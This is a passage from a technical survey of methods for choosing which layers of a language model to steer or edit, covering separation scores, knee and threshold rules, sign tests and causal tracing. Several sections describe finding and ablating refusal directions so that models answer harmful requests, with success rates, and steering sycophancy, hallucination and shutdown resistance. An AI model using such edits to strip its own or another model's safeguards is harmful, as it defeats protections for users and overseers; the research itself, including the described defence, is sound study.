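The median was 83% for the top layer and 97% for the best of three. On Gemma, steering at the layer chosen by $d'$ raised the preference for immediate rewards from 24% to 98%, which matched the full sweep. Results were weaker for hallucination on Llama, where the rate rose from 36% to 48% at the top layer and 66% at the best of three, while the best layer in the sweep reached 80%. For sycophancy on Llama, steering at the chosen layer lowered the rate from 86% to 82%, a difference of two answers on the 50 test questions, though even the best layer reached only 88%.

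A high $d'$ doesn't make the ranking of layers more trustworthy. Hallucination had some of the highest peak values, roughly 5 to 10, and the largest shortfalls. Resistance to shutdown peaked at only 1.7 to 2.5, yet the top-ranked layer came within four points of the best one in all three models. The size of $d'$ was more informative about single answers. For behaviours with high values, the sign of $\kappa$ at the chosen layer almost perfectly separated steered answers that showed the behaviour from those that didn't, but it did little better than chance for behaviours with low values.

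These medians probably overstate how much $d'$ contributes. The search range excluded the first ten layers, which earlier studies had found hard to steer, and the best-of-three figure relies on validation tests to choose among the three. Hundia and colleagues also did not compare their chosen layers with random ones from the same range. Steering tends to work over a broad band of layers, so a random layer with a well-tuned strength might produce a good part of the improvement.

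### Which token to read

Activations for a multiple-choice question can be read at the answer letter, but a free-text answer has no such obvious place, so Hundia and colleagues repeated the study with three options for where to read them. They produced contrasting answers by telling each model in a system prompt to show the behaviour or its opposite, and used 128 pairs to compute the vectors. GPT-4o-mini then graded the steered answers. Strong steering can produce gibberish that is wrongly graded as hallucination, so they discarded any combination of layer and strength at which four or more of the 32 validation answers failed a fluency check.

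| Where the activations come from | Recovered by top layer (median) | Recovered by best of top three (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens of the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the answer begins | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

The last token of an answer is the worst position to use, both for ranking layers and for computing the vector. For hallucination on Gemma, steering at the top-ranked layer left the score unchanged at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best layer reached 0.74. This is possibly because the last token follows a finished answer, so the differences between the sets there may reflect the completed text and play no part in producing it.

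Even the better token positions sometimes led to poor choices of layer. With activations from just before the answer, steering at the top-scoring layer raised hallucination on Llama from 0.28 to 0.44, and the best of the three top-scoring layers raised it to 0.60, when 0.97 was possible. An experimenter who had relied only on the separation scores would not have known that the behaviour could be steered so much further.

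*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about where to read activations. It also scores layers before any steering, by measuring how well activation differences align, and finds that activations at the end of the prompt identify the good layers more clearly than averages over the answer do. It still builds its vectors from the averages, because those steer better. Hundia and colleagues did not test this combination, since they took each score and its vector from the same position. The two results are compatible if the best position for scoring layers differs from the best position for building vectors. Trying both takes little effort because the recordings already exist.

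### Adding consistency

$d'$ treats the two sets as two clouds of points and disregards the fact that each text has a counterpart. Pairs allow a further check, which is whether the individual differences agree with one another. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add this to the Fisher ratio. For pair $i$ at a given layer, let $\delta_i$ be the activation for the text that shows the behaviour minus the activation for its counterpart. The consistency of the layer is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector, and the full score is a plain sum:

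$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\delta_i, v_\ell), \qquad S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell$$

Suppose that at one layer, two pairs have differences (4, 3) and (4, −3). The steering vector is (4, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.8 with it, so the consistency $C$ is 0.8. At a second layer, differences of (4, 1) and (4, −1) give the same steering vector but a consistency of 0.97, so a single vector describes that layer's pairs better. $C$ gives short and long differences equal weight because cosines ignore length.

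LayerNavigator is meant for steering several layers at once, when there are too many combinations to test them all. It selects the $K$ layers with the highest scores, but $K$ has to be chosen separately. Sun, Peng and colleagues report that it aligns the model with the target behaviour better than existing strategies do, with almost no extra computation.

Adding $D$ and $C$ with equal weight is a convention, and because $D$ flattens as $d'$ grows, the two terms don't always affect the ranking equally. Once $d'$ exceeds about 5 at every candidate layer, $D$ varies by little more than a tenth among them, so the ranking depends mostly on consistency, $C$.

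The ranking can also be fragile. Le and Le reworded the training prompts with automated attacks that swap synonyms or alter characters while trying to preserve the meaning. When they ran LayerNavigator again, the top-ranked layer moved by up to 17 positions. This is a worst case, since the attacks search for wordings on which steering fails. A move between two equally good layers would also do no harm, but some of the moves evidently did. In mid-sized and large models, two kinds of vector computed from the reworded prompts steered more robustly than the originals, but LayerNavigator consistently failed to find the layer where they worked best.

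### Scoring the spread of individual differences

TopoSteer, a method from Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, also starts from the differences between paired texts but scores how widely they spread. For each layer, it takes four steps:

1. Standardise each coordinate of the activations by subtracting its mean over all examples and dividing by its standard deviation.
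2. Subtract within each pair to get the differences $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$, and treat them as $N$ points.
3. Join all the points into one network with the least total length of straight lines, which is called a minimum spanning tree.
4. Use the total length of that tree as the score, and steer at the layers with the longest trees.

The first step removes the problem of growing activations. The name comes from topology, because the lengths of the lines are also the distances at which separate clusters merge as the distance that counts as "close" increases.

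Four differences at (2, 0), (5, 0), (2, 4) and (5, 4) form the corners of a rectangle. The shortest tree connecting them uses two sides of length 3 and one of length 4, for a score of 10. If we add 100 to every first coordinate, the steering vector (their average) becomes much longer, but the score is still 10 because the tree's length depends only on the differences' positions relative to one another. The gap between the two sets affects the score only through the standardisation. A coordinate that separates the sets well has a larger overall standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks that coordinate and lowers the score.

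Nguyen and colleagues prove that this score and the Fisher ratio can rank layers in opposite order. Suppose the means of the two sets stay fixed and every activation's deviation from its own mean is multiplied by $\sigma$. Each difference is then the mean difference plus $\sigma$ times its own deviation from that mean. Shifting all the points leaves the tree's length unchanged and stretching them multiplies it, so with $L$ for the length at $\sigma = 1$ the score is $\sigma L$. The Fisher ratio becomes

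$$D(\sigma) = \frac{B}{B + \sigma^2 W}$$

where $B$ is the variation between the sets along $v_\ell$ and $W$ the variation within them. As $\sigma$ grows, the tree lengthens and $D$ falls. With a gap of 4, a standard deviation of 1 and a tree of length 50, $D$ is 0.80. Tripling the deviations brings $D$ down to 0.31 and the tree up to 150. The proof holds the standardisation fixed. If one recalculates it for each $\sigma$, the tree still lengthens but levels off.

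The theorem shows that the two scores can conflict, but not which is right. It also doesn't cover the consistency half of LayerNavigator's score. Intuitively, LayerNavigator's score seems more likely to be right, because when the differences scatter widely, their average describes any one pair poorly and should steer worse. The case for preferring long trees therefore rests on the experiments.

### The selectors compared

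Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on six sets of yes-or-no questions about a persona, such as whether the model is conscientious. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and steered one, two or three layers at a time, always at strength 1. The outcome is the probability of the answer that fits the persona, averaged over the six sets. That gives 15 combinations of model and number of layers, which average out as follows:

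| How the layers were chosen | Average, all models (%) | Average without Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Combinations better than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3 | 78.1 | |
| At random | 77.5 | 81.2 | |
| Discriminability ($D$) alone | 77.1 | 81.6 | 5 of 15 |
| LayerNavigator ($D + C$) | 78.8 | 82.3 | 13 of 15 |
| TopoSteer | 78.9 | 83.1 | 12 of 15 |
| TopoSteer, differences scaled to length 1 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 13 of 15 |

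Separation alone did no better than chance here. This is hard to reconcile with the 83% that Hundia and colleagues report, since $D$ and $d'$ rank layers identically on the same activations. Strength may partly explain the difference. Hundia and colleagues tuned it at each layer, whereas a fixed strength of 1 can be too weak at a layer that would have responded well to a higher one. They also searched a narrower range of layers. A random baseline is hard to beat, and LayerNavigator leads it by only 1.4 percentage points on average. It leads $D$ alone by 1.7 points, so the consistency term does seem to help.

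TopoSteer's main form and LayerNavigator each win seven of the 15 combinations and tie in the other. The TopoSteer variant that scales every difference to length 1 beats LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15. Without Qwen2.5-3B, that variant's average lead shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.5.

That variant's success also undermines the argument for the method. Nguyen and colleagues object that LayerNavigator's consistency term discards the lengths of the differences, but their own best-performing variant discards them too. Once every difference has length 1, a long tree means that the differences point in many directions, which is roughly the opposite of consistency. Nothing in the theory explains why adding consistency to $D$ and rewarding its near-opposite both improve on chance.

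In the most striking case, conscientiousness with Qwen2.5-3B, LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23, and the persona's answer had a probability of 51.6%. The length-1 variant selected layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model, and the probability was 84.9%. The depth limit of Arditi and colleagues would have excluded those three layers. Their concern about directions that only promote one word also applies here, because the outcome is the probability of a one-word answer. But a plain push towards "Yes" can't be the whole explanation, since the persona's answer was "Yes" in only half of the questions used to compute the vectors. Free-text answers would show whether those layers control the behaviour.

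When several layers are steered together, scores from the unedited model may no longer apply after the first edit. Nguyen and colleagues tried recomputing the vectors and scores after each added layer, but for three layers this raised LayerNavigator's average only from 78.9% to 79.2%.

### Comparing activations after the edit

*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that falls between scoring and testing. It runs the edited model but judges the edit by the resulting activations rather than the model's words. Siu and colleagues wanted to replace Arditi and colleagues' rule, which requires knowing the opening words of a model's refusals. Opening words are an unreliable sign of refusal, because a model can refuse with "Here's why I cannot help" and can open a helpful answer with "I".

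COSMIC starts from the same candidate vectors as the earlier rule and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between harmful and harmless prompts at each layer, and keep the 10% of layers where it is lowest. These are the layers at which to measure, and the edit can take place elsewhere.
2. For each candidate, add the vector on harmless prompts and ablate it on harmful ones, and record the average activations at the measuring layers in both cases.
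3. Check whether each edit has turned one kind of prompt into the other. With $\bar a$ for the average on harmless prompts, $\bar b$ for the average on harmful ones, and $+$ and $-$ for addition and ablation, the score is

$$\cos(\bar a_{+}, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_{-})$$

4. Take the candidate with the highest score, leaving out late layers and any direction whose removal changes the model's output on harmless prompts too much.

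Because of the last step, COSMIC depends on output probabilities to limit damage, although it doesn't need to detect refusals. Siu and colleagues chose cosine similarity over distance because distance would penalise an edit for inducing a behaviour more strongly than it appears in the reference prompts.

On eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, COSMIC was generally competitive with the rule based on opening words and occasionally worse. It has a clearer advantage when a model refuses every request, because a rule that looks for refusals then can't tell which directions work. Siu and colleagues used a system prompt to create this condition in six models. When they applied the prompt only while choosing among directions, the chosen directions worked nearly as well for ablation as those chosen without it, and the share of harmful requests that the models answered changed by at most two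 percentage points. Results for inducing refusals were less stable, and the refusal rate on Llama-3.1-70B fell by 24 points.

The vectors themselves were not robust to the system prompt. Qwen2.5-72B answered 89% of harmful requests after ablation when the system prompt affected only the selection, but 17% when it was also present for the prompts that define the vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 63% to 84%, so COSMIC's usual choice for that model was much less effective than the best available direction.

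COSMIC also depends on the two kinds of prompt looking different somewhere in the network. In Gemma-2-27B-IT their cosine similarity was unusually high, and ablating the chosen direction did not get the model to answer any of the harmful requests. The rule based on opening words found no usable direction for that model either. For models that rarely refuse, Siu and colleagues manually restricted the measuring layers to the second half of the network, to match the pattern in ordinary models. They describe the 10% cut-off as a useful heuristic that may not suit every model.

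## Deciding how many layers to keep: knee points, thresholds and sign tests

A separation score ranks the layers but doesn't determine how many to edit. LayerNavigator leaves that number to the experimenter, and COSMIC measures at a fixed 10% of layers. Other methods calculate the number from the activations by finding a bend in the ranked scores, keeping every layer above a threshold, or applying a yes-or-no test to each layer.

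### One layer or several

Steering at a single layer was enough for Panickssery and colleagues, but in *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found a case where it wasn't. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and prompted it after each sentence to rate how happy or sad the story was from 0 to 10. They tried to shift these ratings by adding a vector for one emotion.

When the vector consisted of a probe's weights, steering at one layer did not change the ratings. Probes at other depths detected the change at the layer where it was added, but the effect disappeared a few layers later. Steering at layers 7 to 14 together made the effect last to the output. With difference-in-means vectors, steering at one layer was enough to change the ratings.

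Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a change. Alternatively, the probes at layers 8 and 12 may measure different directions, so the added vector could still be in the residual stream at layer 12 without affecting the probe's output there. Steering at eight layers adds eight vectors, each fitted to its own layer, so the improvement might come from the better fit rather than the repetition. Adding the layer-8 vector at all eight layers would help separate these two explanations.

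Ablation should need more layers than addition, because any layer outside the edit can write the direction back. But a few layers may be enough for refusal. In an informal test on Qwen 1.8B, ablating the refusal direction at layers 14 to 17 worked roughly as well as ablating it at every layer, and ablating it before or after that range made little difference. In other informal tests, on Qwen and Qwen2.5 models, ablating one to three layers had a minimal effect, and it took seven or more to match ablating every layer.

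These results may be compatible, because the blocks in the Qwen and Qwen2.5 tests were centred on the layer that supplied the direction. If the layers that matter are 14 to 17 and the direction comes from layer 14, a centred block must cover seven layers, 11 to 17, to include all four. The number of layers an edit needs therefore depends on how well the block is placed.

The number of layers to keep also depends on the strength of the edit, because the effects of editing several layers add up, as they probably did in Bajwa and Poesio's five-layer edit for sycophancy. A fair comparison of one layer with five would therefore require retuning the strength separately for each.

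### The knee of a ranked list

When the best layers score much higher than the rest, a plot of the ranked scores bends sharply where the good layers end. A knee rule finds this bend automatically. A common version is Kneedle, which Satopää and colleagues introduced in 2011 and which is based on the curve's distance from a straight line.

Let the scores in descending order be $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The rule first rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1:

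$$x_i = \frac{i-1}{n-1}, \qquad y_i = \frac{s_i - s_n}{s_1 - s_n}$$

The curve now starts at (0, 1) and ends at (1, 0). The straight line between those two points is the chord, and the gap between the curve and the chord at rank $i$ is

$$g_i = x_i + y_i - 1$$

The gap is positive where the curve lies above the chord, and the knee is the point with the largest gap. Measuring at right angles to the chord instead of vertically divides every gap by $\sqrt{2}$, so the knee stays the same.

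Suppose ten layers have scores with one steep drop:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.29 | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0 |

Most people would keep four layers. Choosing the point farthest above the chord gives the same result, but choosing the point farthest below it, or farthest on either side, puts the knee at the fifth layer, whose score is only 3. The experimenter therefore has to decide which side of the chord to use and whether to keep the layer at the knee, even when the right cutoff is obvious.

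Ranked scores can also decline smoothly. In the list 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1, 3.3, 2.6, 2.1, 1.7, 1.3, each score is about four fifths of the one before, so no clear point separates the good layers from the rest. The curve lies below the chord, and the rule puts the knee at the fifth layer, where the gap between them is largest, at 0.234. The gap at the fourth layer is 0.230, so the two layers are nearly tied.

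If the experimenter lists only the first six of these layers, the knee moves to the third, because on a curve like this one the gap keeps growing as long as each drop is larger than the average drop over the whole list. With ten layers, the average drop is 8.7/9, or about 0.97. The drop from the fourth layer to the fifth is 1.0 and the next is 0.8, so the knee is at the fifth. With six layers, the average drop is 6.7/5 = 1.34 and the first three drops are 2, 1.6 and 1.3, so the knee is at the third. Adding weak layers to the end of the list lowers the average drop, so the rule keeps more of the layers above them.

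For a smooth curve of the form $e^{-\lambda t}$ between $t = 0$ and $t = T$, the gap is largest where the curve is parallel to the chord, which gives

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\lambda T}{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}$$

The knee is at rank $t^* + 1$, rounded to a nearby whole number. When each score is four fifths of the one before ($\lambda = 0.223$), the rule keeps 3 of 6 layers, 5 of 10, 10 of 32 and 14 of 80, even though the strongest scores are the same in every case. Leaving out the early layers before ranking, as Hundia and colleagues did, can therefore change how many of the remaining layers a knee rule keeps.

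### How the scale changes the knee

The knee also depends on the units of the score. Suppose the ten smoothly declining numbers are values of $d'$. Squaring them keeps the ranking but moves the knee from the fifth layer to the fourth. The logarithms of the $d'$ values fall on a nearly straight line, which has no clear knee. The matching Fisher ratios are 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.87, 0.81, 0.73, 0.63, 0.52, 0.42 and 0.30. These drop slowly at first and faster later, so their curve lies above the chord. A rule that measures gaps below the chord therefore finds no knee between the two ends.

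Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026) report making this kind of mistake in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*. They wanted to choose how many attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer) a small transformer should have. Their method trains a second network to compress text representations, ranks the compressed dimensions by how much each varies, and uses the knee of the ranked list to set the number of heads.

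Their early detector measured distance above the chord, but lists of this kind drop steeply and then flatten, so they lie below it. In tests on artificial lists of 64 values, the detector returned 1 or 64 on all 15 lists without noise, and 1, 2, 63 or 64 on all 260 noisy lists, depending on the noise. For layers, an error like this would mean editing one layer or nearly all of them. After they switched to measuring distance below the chord, the detector found the correct point in all 180 noisy lists made of two straight segments. That is good evidence that the rule works on lists with a corner, which smoothly declining lists lack.

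Boya and colleagues also used a knee to set $\beta$, a penalty that makes the compressing network use fewer dimensions. They plotted its reconstruction error at ten values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 8, on a linear axis, and found the knee at 4, where the estimated number of dimensions was 9.2. A logarithmic axis is a natural choice for values spaced this way. Recalculating from their figures with that axis puts the point furthest from the chord at $\beta = 1$, where the estimate was 17.0.

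Their main experiment found that 10 heads did as well as 32 on two classification tasks. They point out that this shows that 10 heads are enough, but not that the knee was the right place to stop, since they tried no other numbers. Knee rules for choosing which layers to edit also appear to have no published controlled test, on refusal or any other behaviour. Such a test would take one ranking, edit the top layer, then the top two, the top three and so on, retune the strength each time, and check whether the best number tends to be near the knee. It would also need a simple rule for comparison, such as always keeping three layers.

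### Ranked scores and trade-offs

A knee can also appear on a frontier, a curve that shows how much of one goal an experimenter must give up to get more of another. Each point is a tested edit, plotted by its damage and its effect on the behaviour. Suppose that editing 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers raises the rate of a behaviour by 50, 80, 88 and 90 percentage points, and lowers capability scores by 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 4 points. The knee is at 4 layers, because going from 2 to 4 adds 30 points of behaviour and loses 0.3 points of capability, whereas going from 4 to 8 adds only 8 points and loses 1.5.

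The knee is calculated the same way on a frontier as on ranked scores, but it means something different. On a frontier, it marks the point where further damage starts to bring less behaviour change per unit of damage than the average, which an experimenter may care about. The knee in a ranked list only shows where separation scores start to fall more slowly, and the edit's effect may not level off at the same place. However, a frontier requires running and measuring every edit on it. An experimenter who already knows how much damage is acceptable doesn't need a knee. With a limit of 0.3 points of capability, they would choose 2 layers in this example.

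Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, combine a knee in a ranked list with a comparison of two goals. They fine-tune models on new tasks and want to limit forgetting of old ones. Their unit is smaller than a layer. A weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength, and they call each pair of directions a channel. Before training, they estimate two numbers for every channel: how much changing it would help with the new task, and how much it would disturb the layer's output on general text. The selection within each weight matrix then has three steps:

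1. Rank the channels by the logarithm of their forgetting cost, find the knee with Kneedle, and discard every channel that costs more.
2. Discard any channel if another is at least as good on both benefit and cost and better on one of them.
3. Compute the log of benefit minus the log of cost for the rest, and split them into two groups with Otsu's method, which chooses the cut that puts the group averages furthest apart, weighted by group size. Keep the group with the higher values.

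The knee here only removes expensive channels, and later steps can drop more of the channels it lets through. A method that took its final list of layers directly from the knee would have no later step to correct a knee that came too late and let too many through. Neither method restores anything the knee wrongly removed.

Wang and colleagues keep every channel in the first step if Kneedle finds no knee. Kneedle can easily find none in a short list, because the full method accepts a gap as a knee only if the gap later shrinks by more than a sensitivity setting times the average spacing between the points. With the sensitivity set to 1, as Wang and colleagues set it, the list of six layers has no knee, since the spacing is 0.2 and the largest gap is only 0.137. A layer selector with the same fallback would keep all six layers, whereas the plain chord rule keeps three.

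### Fixed thresholds

A threshold keeps every layer whose score is above a set value. Unlike a knee, it doesn't move when someone adds weak layers to the list:

| Rule | Layers kept, list with a steep drop | Layers kept, smooth list | Layers kept, top six of the smooth list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap below the chord | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Otsu's method | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Every score above 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

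The difficulty is to find a value that suits different models and behaviours, since a cut-off of 5 would be useless for scores that never exceed 1. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, get around this by using a score with a fixed scale. They treat each layer's steering vector as a classifier for the prompts that produced it and compute its F1 score. With $P$ for precision (the share of prompts classified as positive that really are) and $R$ for recall (the share of positive prompts that the classifier finds), this is

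$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They steer at every layer where $F_1$ is above 0.7 and use this threshold for all six models and all datasets.

The $F_1$ threshold of 0.7 is fairly lenient. If the two sets are equally large and normally distributed with the same spread, and the cut-off is halfway between their means, then $F_1 = \Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. An $F_1$ of 0.7 then corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.05. A layer with no real difference between the sets could pass, since the earlier example with 128 examples per set had a $d'$ of 1.25 by chance, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.73. Vogels and colleagues score each vector on the data it came from, so some of the layers they keep could have passed by chance.

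$F_1$ also depends on the proportion of examples that are positive. A classifier that labels everything positive has an $F_1$ of 0.67 on balanced data, just under the threshold, but 0.75 when 60% of the examples are positive. Vogels and colleagues sort prompts by how the model naturally responds to them, so their sets may differ in size. Balancing the sets, or using a measure that ignores their sizes, would make the threshold comparable across behaviours.

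In tests on Gemma-2-2B across five datasets, steering got worse once the threshold rose above about 0.8. The proposed explanation is that a strict threshold leaves too few places to steer. In this setting, dropping useful layers seems to do more harm than keeping weak ones.

That may not carry over to other methods, because this one limits the steering strength at every layer. For each token and layer, it computes the largest strength that keeps the steered activation within the region containing 95% of the examples showing the behaviour. If no strength reaches that region, it uses the one that comes closest. In open-ended generation with Gemma-2-2B, the strengths averaged between 0.12 and 0.33 on three datasets. A fixed strength of 1 at the same layers would move the activations several times as far, so steering extra layers would be more likely to do damage.

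### A noise floor from shuffled labels

An experimenter can measure how high a layer scores by chance instead of choosing a threshold by hand. They shuffle the labels at random, so that each "positive" set contains both kinds of prompt and any remaining separation is due to chance, then compute the score again. Repeating this many times gives a range of chance scores for each layer that accounts for the number of examples and dimensions.

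Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried such a noise floor in a defence against the weight edit that removes refusals. Their defence fine-tunes a model until harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart along the refusal direction, so at every training step it has to pick the layers that still separate them. The score is based on the square of $d'$. With $z_\ell$ for the true score at layer $\ell$ minus the average of 50 scores with shuffled labels, a layer remains eligible if

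$$z_\ell > c \cdot \text{MAD}_\ell$$

Here MAD is the median absolute deviation of the shuffled scores, which measures how far they typically lie from their median, and $c$ sets how clearly a layer must stand out. Training acts on the layer with the largest $z_\ell$ among the eligible layers whose scores are still falling, and stops when no layer is above the floor.

Brugere and colleagues tried values of $c$ from 1.1 to 3.0 on two models, with two training runs for each setting. They measured a combined score for safety under attack, quality of the answers and retained knowledge. On Qwen2.5-7B, the version with the noise floor scored about as well as the version without it up to $c = 2.0$, where it scored 0.816, but its score dropped to 0.691 at 3.0. On Mistral-7B, it scored considerably worse than the version without the noise floor, with 0.598 at 2.0 and 0.514 at 3.0. Training on Mistral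 stopped after an average of 68 to 107 steps out of 150, depending on $c$, so it may have ended too early. Brugere and colleagues conclude that the noise floor's usefulness may depend on the model. Since they chose layers for fine-tuning, the results are only indirect evidence about steering.

At the lower values of $c$, layers can easily pass by chance. If shuffled scores followed a normal distribution, a layer with no signal would pass 23% of the time at $c = 1.1$, 9% of the time at 2.0 and 2% at 3.0. In a 32-layer model with no signal in any layer, about seven layers would pass at 1.1, three at 2.0 and fewer than one at 3.0. Avoiding chance selections therefore requires a high $c$, but the results on both models were worse at 3.0 than at 2.0.

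A noise floor also falls as the number of examples grows. Going from 128 to 512 examples per set halves the $d'$ that chance produces. With enough data, even a tiny difference passes, so the number of layers kept depends partly on how many prompts the experimenter collected. Shuffled labels are therefore good for excluding layers that carry no information about the behaviour, but not for deciding how many of the remaining layers to edit.

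### The opposite-sign test

Dang and Ngo use a test with no adjustable threshold. Their method, Selective Steering, first chooses one direction for the whole model. It computes a difference-in-means vector at every layer and takes the one with the highest average cosine similarity to all the others, scaled to length 1. With $r$ for this direction, the method steers at layer $\ell$ only if

$$(\mu_\ell^+ \cdot r)\,(\mu_\ell^- \cdot r) < 0$$

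The means of the two sets must lie on opposite sides of zero along $r$. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful and harmless requests both lie near zero in the early layers and overlap heavily. They move to opposite sides in the middle layers, and the separation weakens in the late layers.

The test depends on where zero is as well as on how far apart the sets are. In the two-dimensional example from the start of this report, the means are (5, 4) and (2, 0), and $r$ is (0.6, 0.8). Their positions along $r$ are 6.2 and 1.2, both positive, so the layer fails even though the means are 5 apart. Subtracting (3, 3) from every activation would change the positions to 2 and −3, and the layer would pass though the sets would be no further apart. A layer with positions of 0.01 and −0.01 would also pass, though its means would be only 0.02 apart along $r$.

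The sign test suits some edits better than others. Selective Steering rotates activations around zero in a plane that contains $r$, without changing their length, and the angle sets the strength. If the two sets are on opposite sides of zero, a rotation can turn one towards the other. The test also suits ablation, which moves activations to zero along the direction, because zero lies between the two means only at layers that pass. The position of zero doesn't affect how far apart the sets are, so there is little reason to expect the test to find good layers for adding a vector.

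To test the rule, Dang and Ngo compared it with four other ways of choosing layers for the same rotation. They used 104 harmful requests and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, and how often it refused. Each cell gives harmful answers first and refusals second:

| Layers steered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0% / 99% | 0% / 98% | 2% / 97% |
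| First half | 0% / 99% | 0% / 99% | 1% / 99% |
| Second half | 4% / 95% | 0% / 94% | 24% / 69% |
| All | 31% / 0% | 55% / 1% | 28% / 0% |
| Layers that pass the sign test | 74% / 0% | 85% / 0% | 68% / 0% |

Steering a random half of the layers had almost no effect on refusals, even though that half should include about half of the layers that pass the test. This fits the informal ablation results on Qwen models, where editing too few layers achieved little. Steering all layers removed refusals as completely as steering the selected ones, but the answers were often not harmful either, because uniform steering tends to produce repetitive or garbled text. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, another classifier, PolyGuard, rated 98% of the answers from uniform steering as unsafe, but Dang and Ngo found from examples that it flags incoherent text. The sign test is therefore useful mainly because it avoids unnecessary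 edits that break the output.

The comparison is biased towards the sign test, however. Dang and Ngo chose the angle that worked best for the layers passing the test and used it for all five sets of layers. A smaller angle might have suited uniform steering better, since rotating at more layers changes the activations more. They also picked these three models because the method had performed well on them.

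The main results, in which each method used its own best angle, suggest that the angle matters a great deal. Adaptive Angular Steering, which rotates at every layer but only changes activations that already point along the chosen direction, reached 67% on Gemma-2-9B. Selective Steering reached 68%, while uniform steering at the borrowed angle had managed 28%. Adaptive Angular Steering and Selective Steering tied on Llama-3.1-8B, at 78%, and on Qwen2.5-7B, at 88%. Selective Steering did much better on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 74% compared with 39%, and led by less on Qwen2.5-3B, with 85% compared with 70%. The methods use different formulas for the rotation, so these figures don't isolate the effect of layer choice.

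The rotation formula matters too. When Dang and Ngo kept the selected layers and the angle but replaced their rotation with an older one that changes the length of activations, the rate of harmful answers fell to 3% or less on all three models. That test also reused an angle chosen for their own formula. A fair comparison of the five sets of layers would tune the angle separately for each set. Testing angles 10 degrees apart would require 36 settings per set and 18,720 answers per model. The tuning would also need different requests from the final test.

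## Tracing causes to find the layer

A separation score can rank a layer highly because of a difference that has no effect on the output. Causal methods avoid this problem by changing something inside the model and measuring how the output changes. A layer sweep does that too, but it tests the finished edit at every layer. Causal tracing and its successors instead measure how much the unedited model's output depends on each layer, on the assumption that an edit will work best where the dependence is strongest.

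Researchers first tested this assumption on factual knowledge, where the correct output is often a single word and so is easy to measure.

### Following a fact through the layers

Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. They used it to choose the layers for two methods of knowledge editing, ROME and MEMIT. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the procedure, which for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" goes as follows:

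1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt once more, but at one token and one layer, overwrite the activation with the one saved in step 1. The remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

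The tracing effect is the recovered share:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.47, the effect would be 0.469/0.922, or about half. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. Restoring more neighbouring layers together produces larger effects, so in practice researchers restore five or ten at once, but this makes it harder to tell which layer is responsible.

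Tracing results, averaged over many facts, pointed to the feed-forward parts of early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. ROME therefore rewrites the output matrix of one feed-forward part. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, it edits layer 6 by default. MEMIT spreads a similar change over several layers. Both methods changed facts successfully, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

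### The regression of 2023

A successful edit at the traced layer doesn't show that an edit elsewhere would have failed. Hase and colleagues therefore traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at each of nine layers. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

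At layer 6, the strength of a fact's tracing effect had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with how easily the fact could be rewritten there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers, so tracing was not a good guide to which layer to edit. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range of 4–9 that ROME and MEMIT edit.

Hase and colleagues then used regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

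The 94.7% figure probably overstates how much the exact layer matters. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must come from the low score at the last layer. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little variance for tracing to explain. But the result was similar for the score on paraphrased prompts, which had more room to vary. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in that score, and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points.

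Perhaps tracing would be more useful for a different kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried five kinds, each with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The ranges below cover the four methods:

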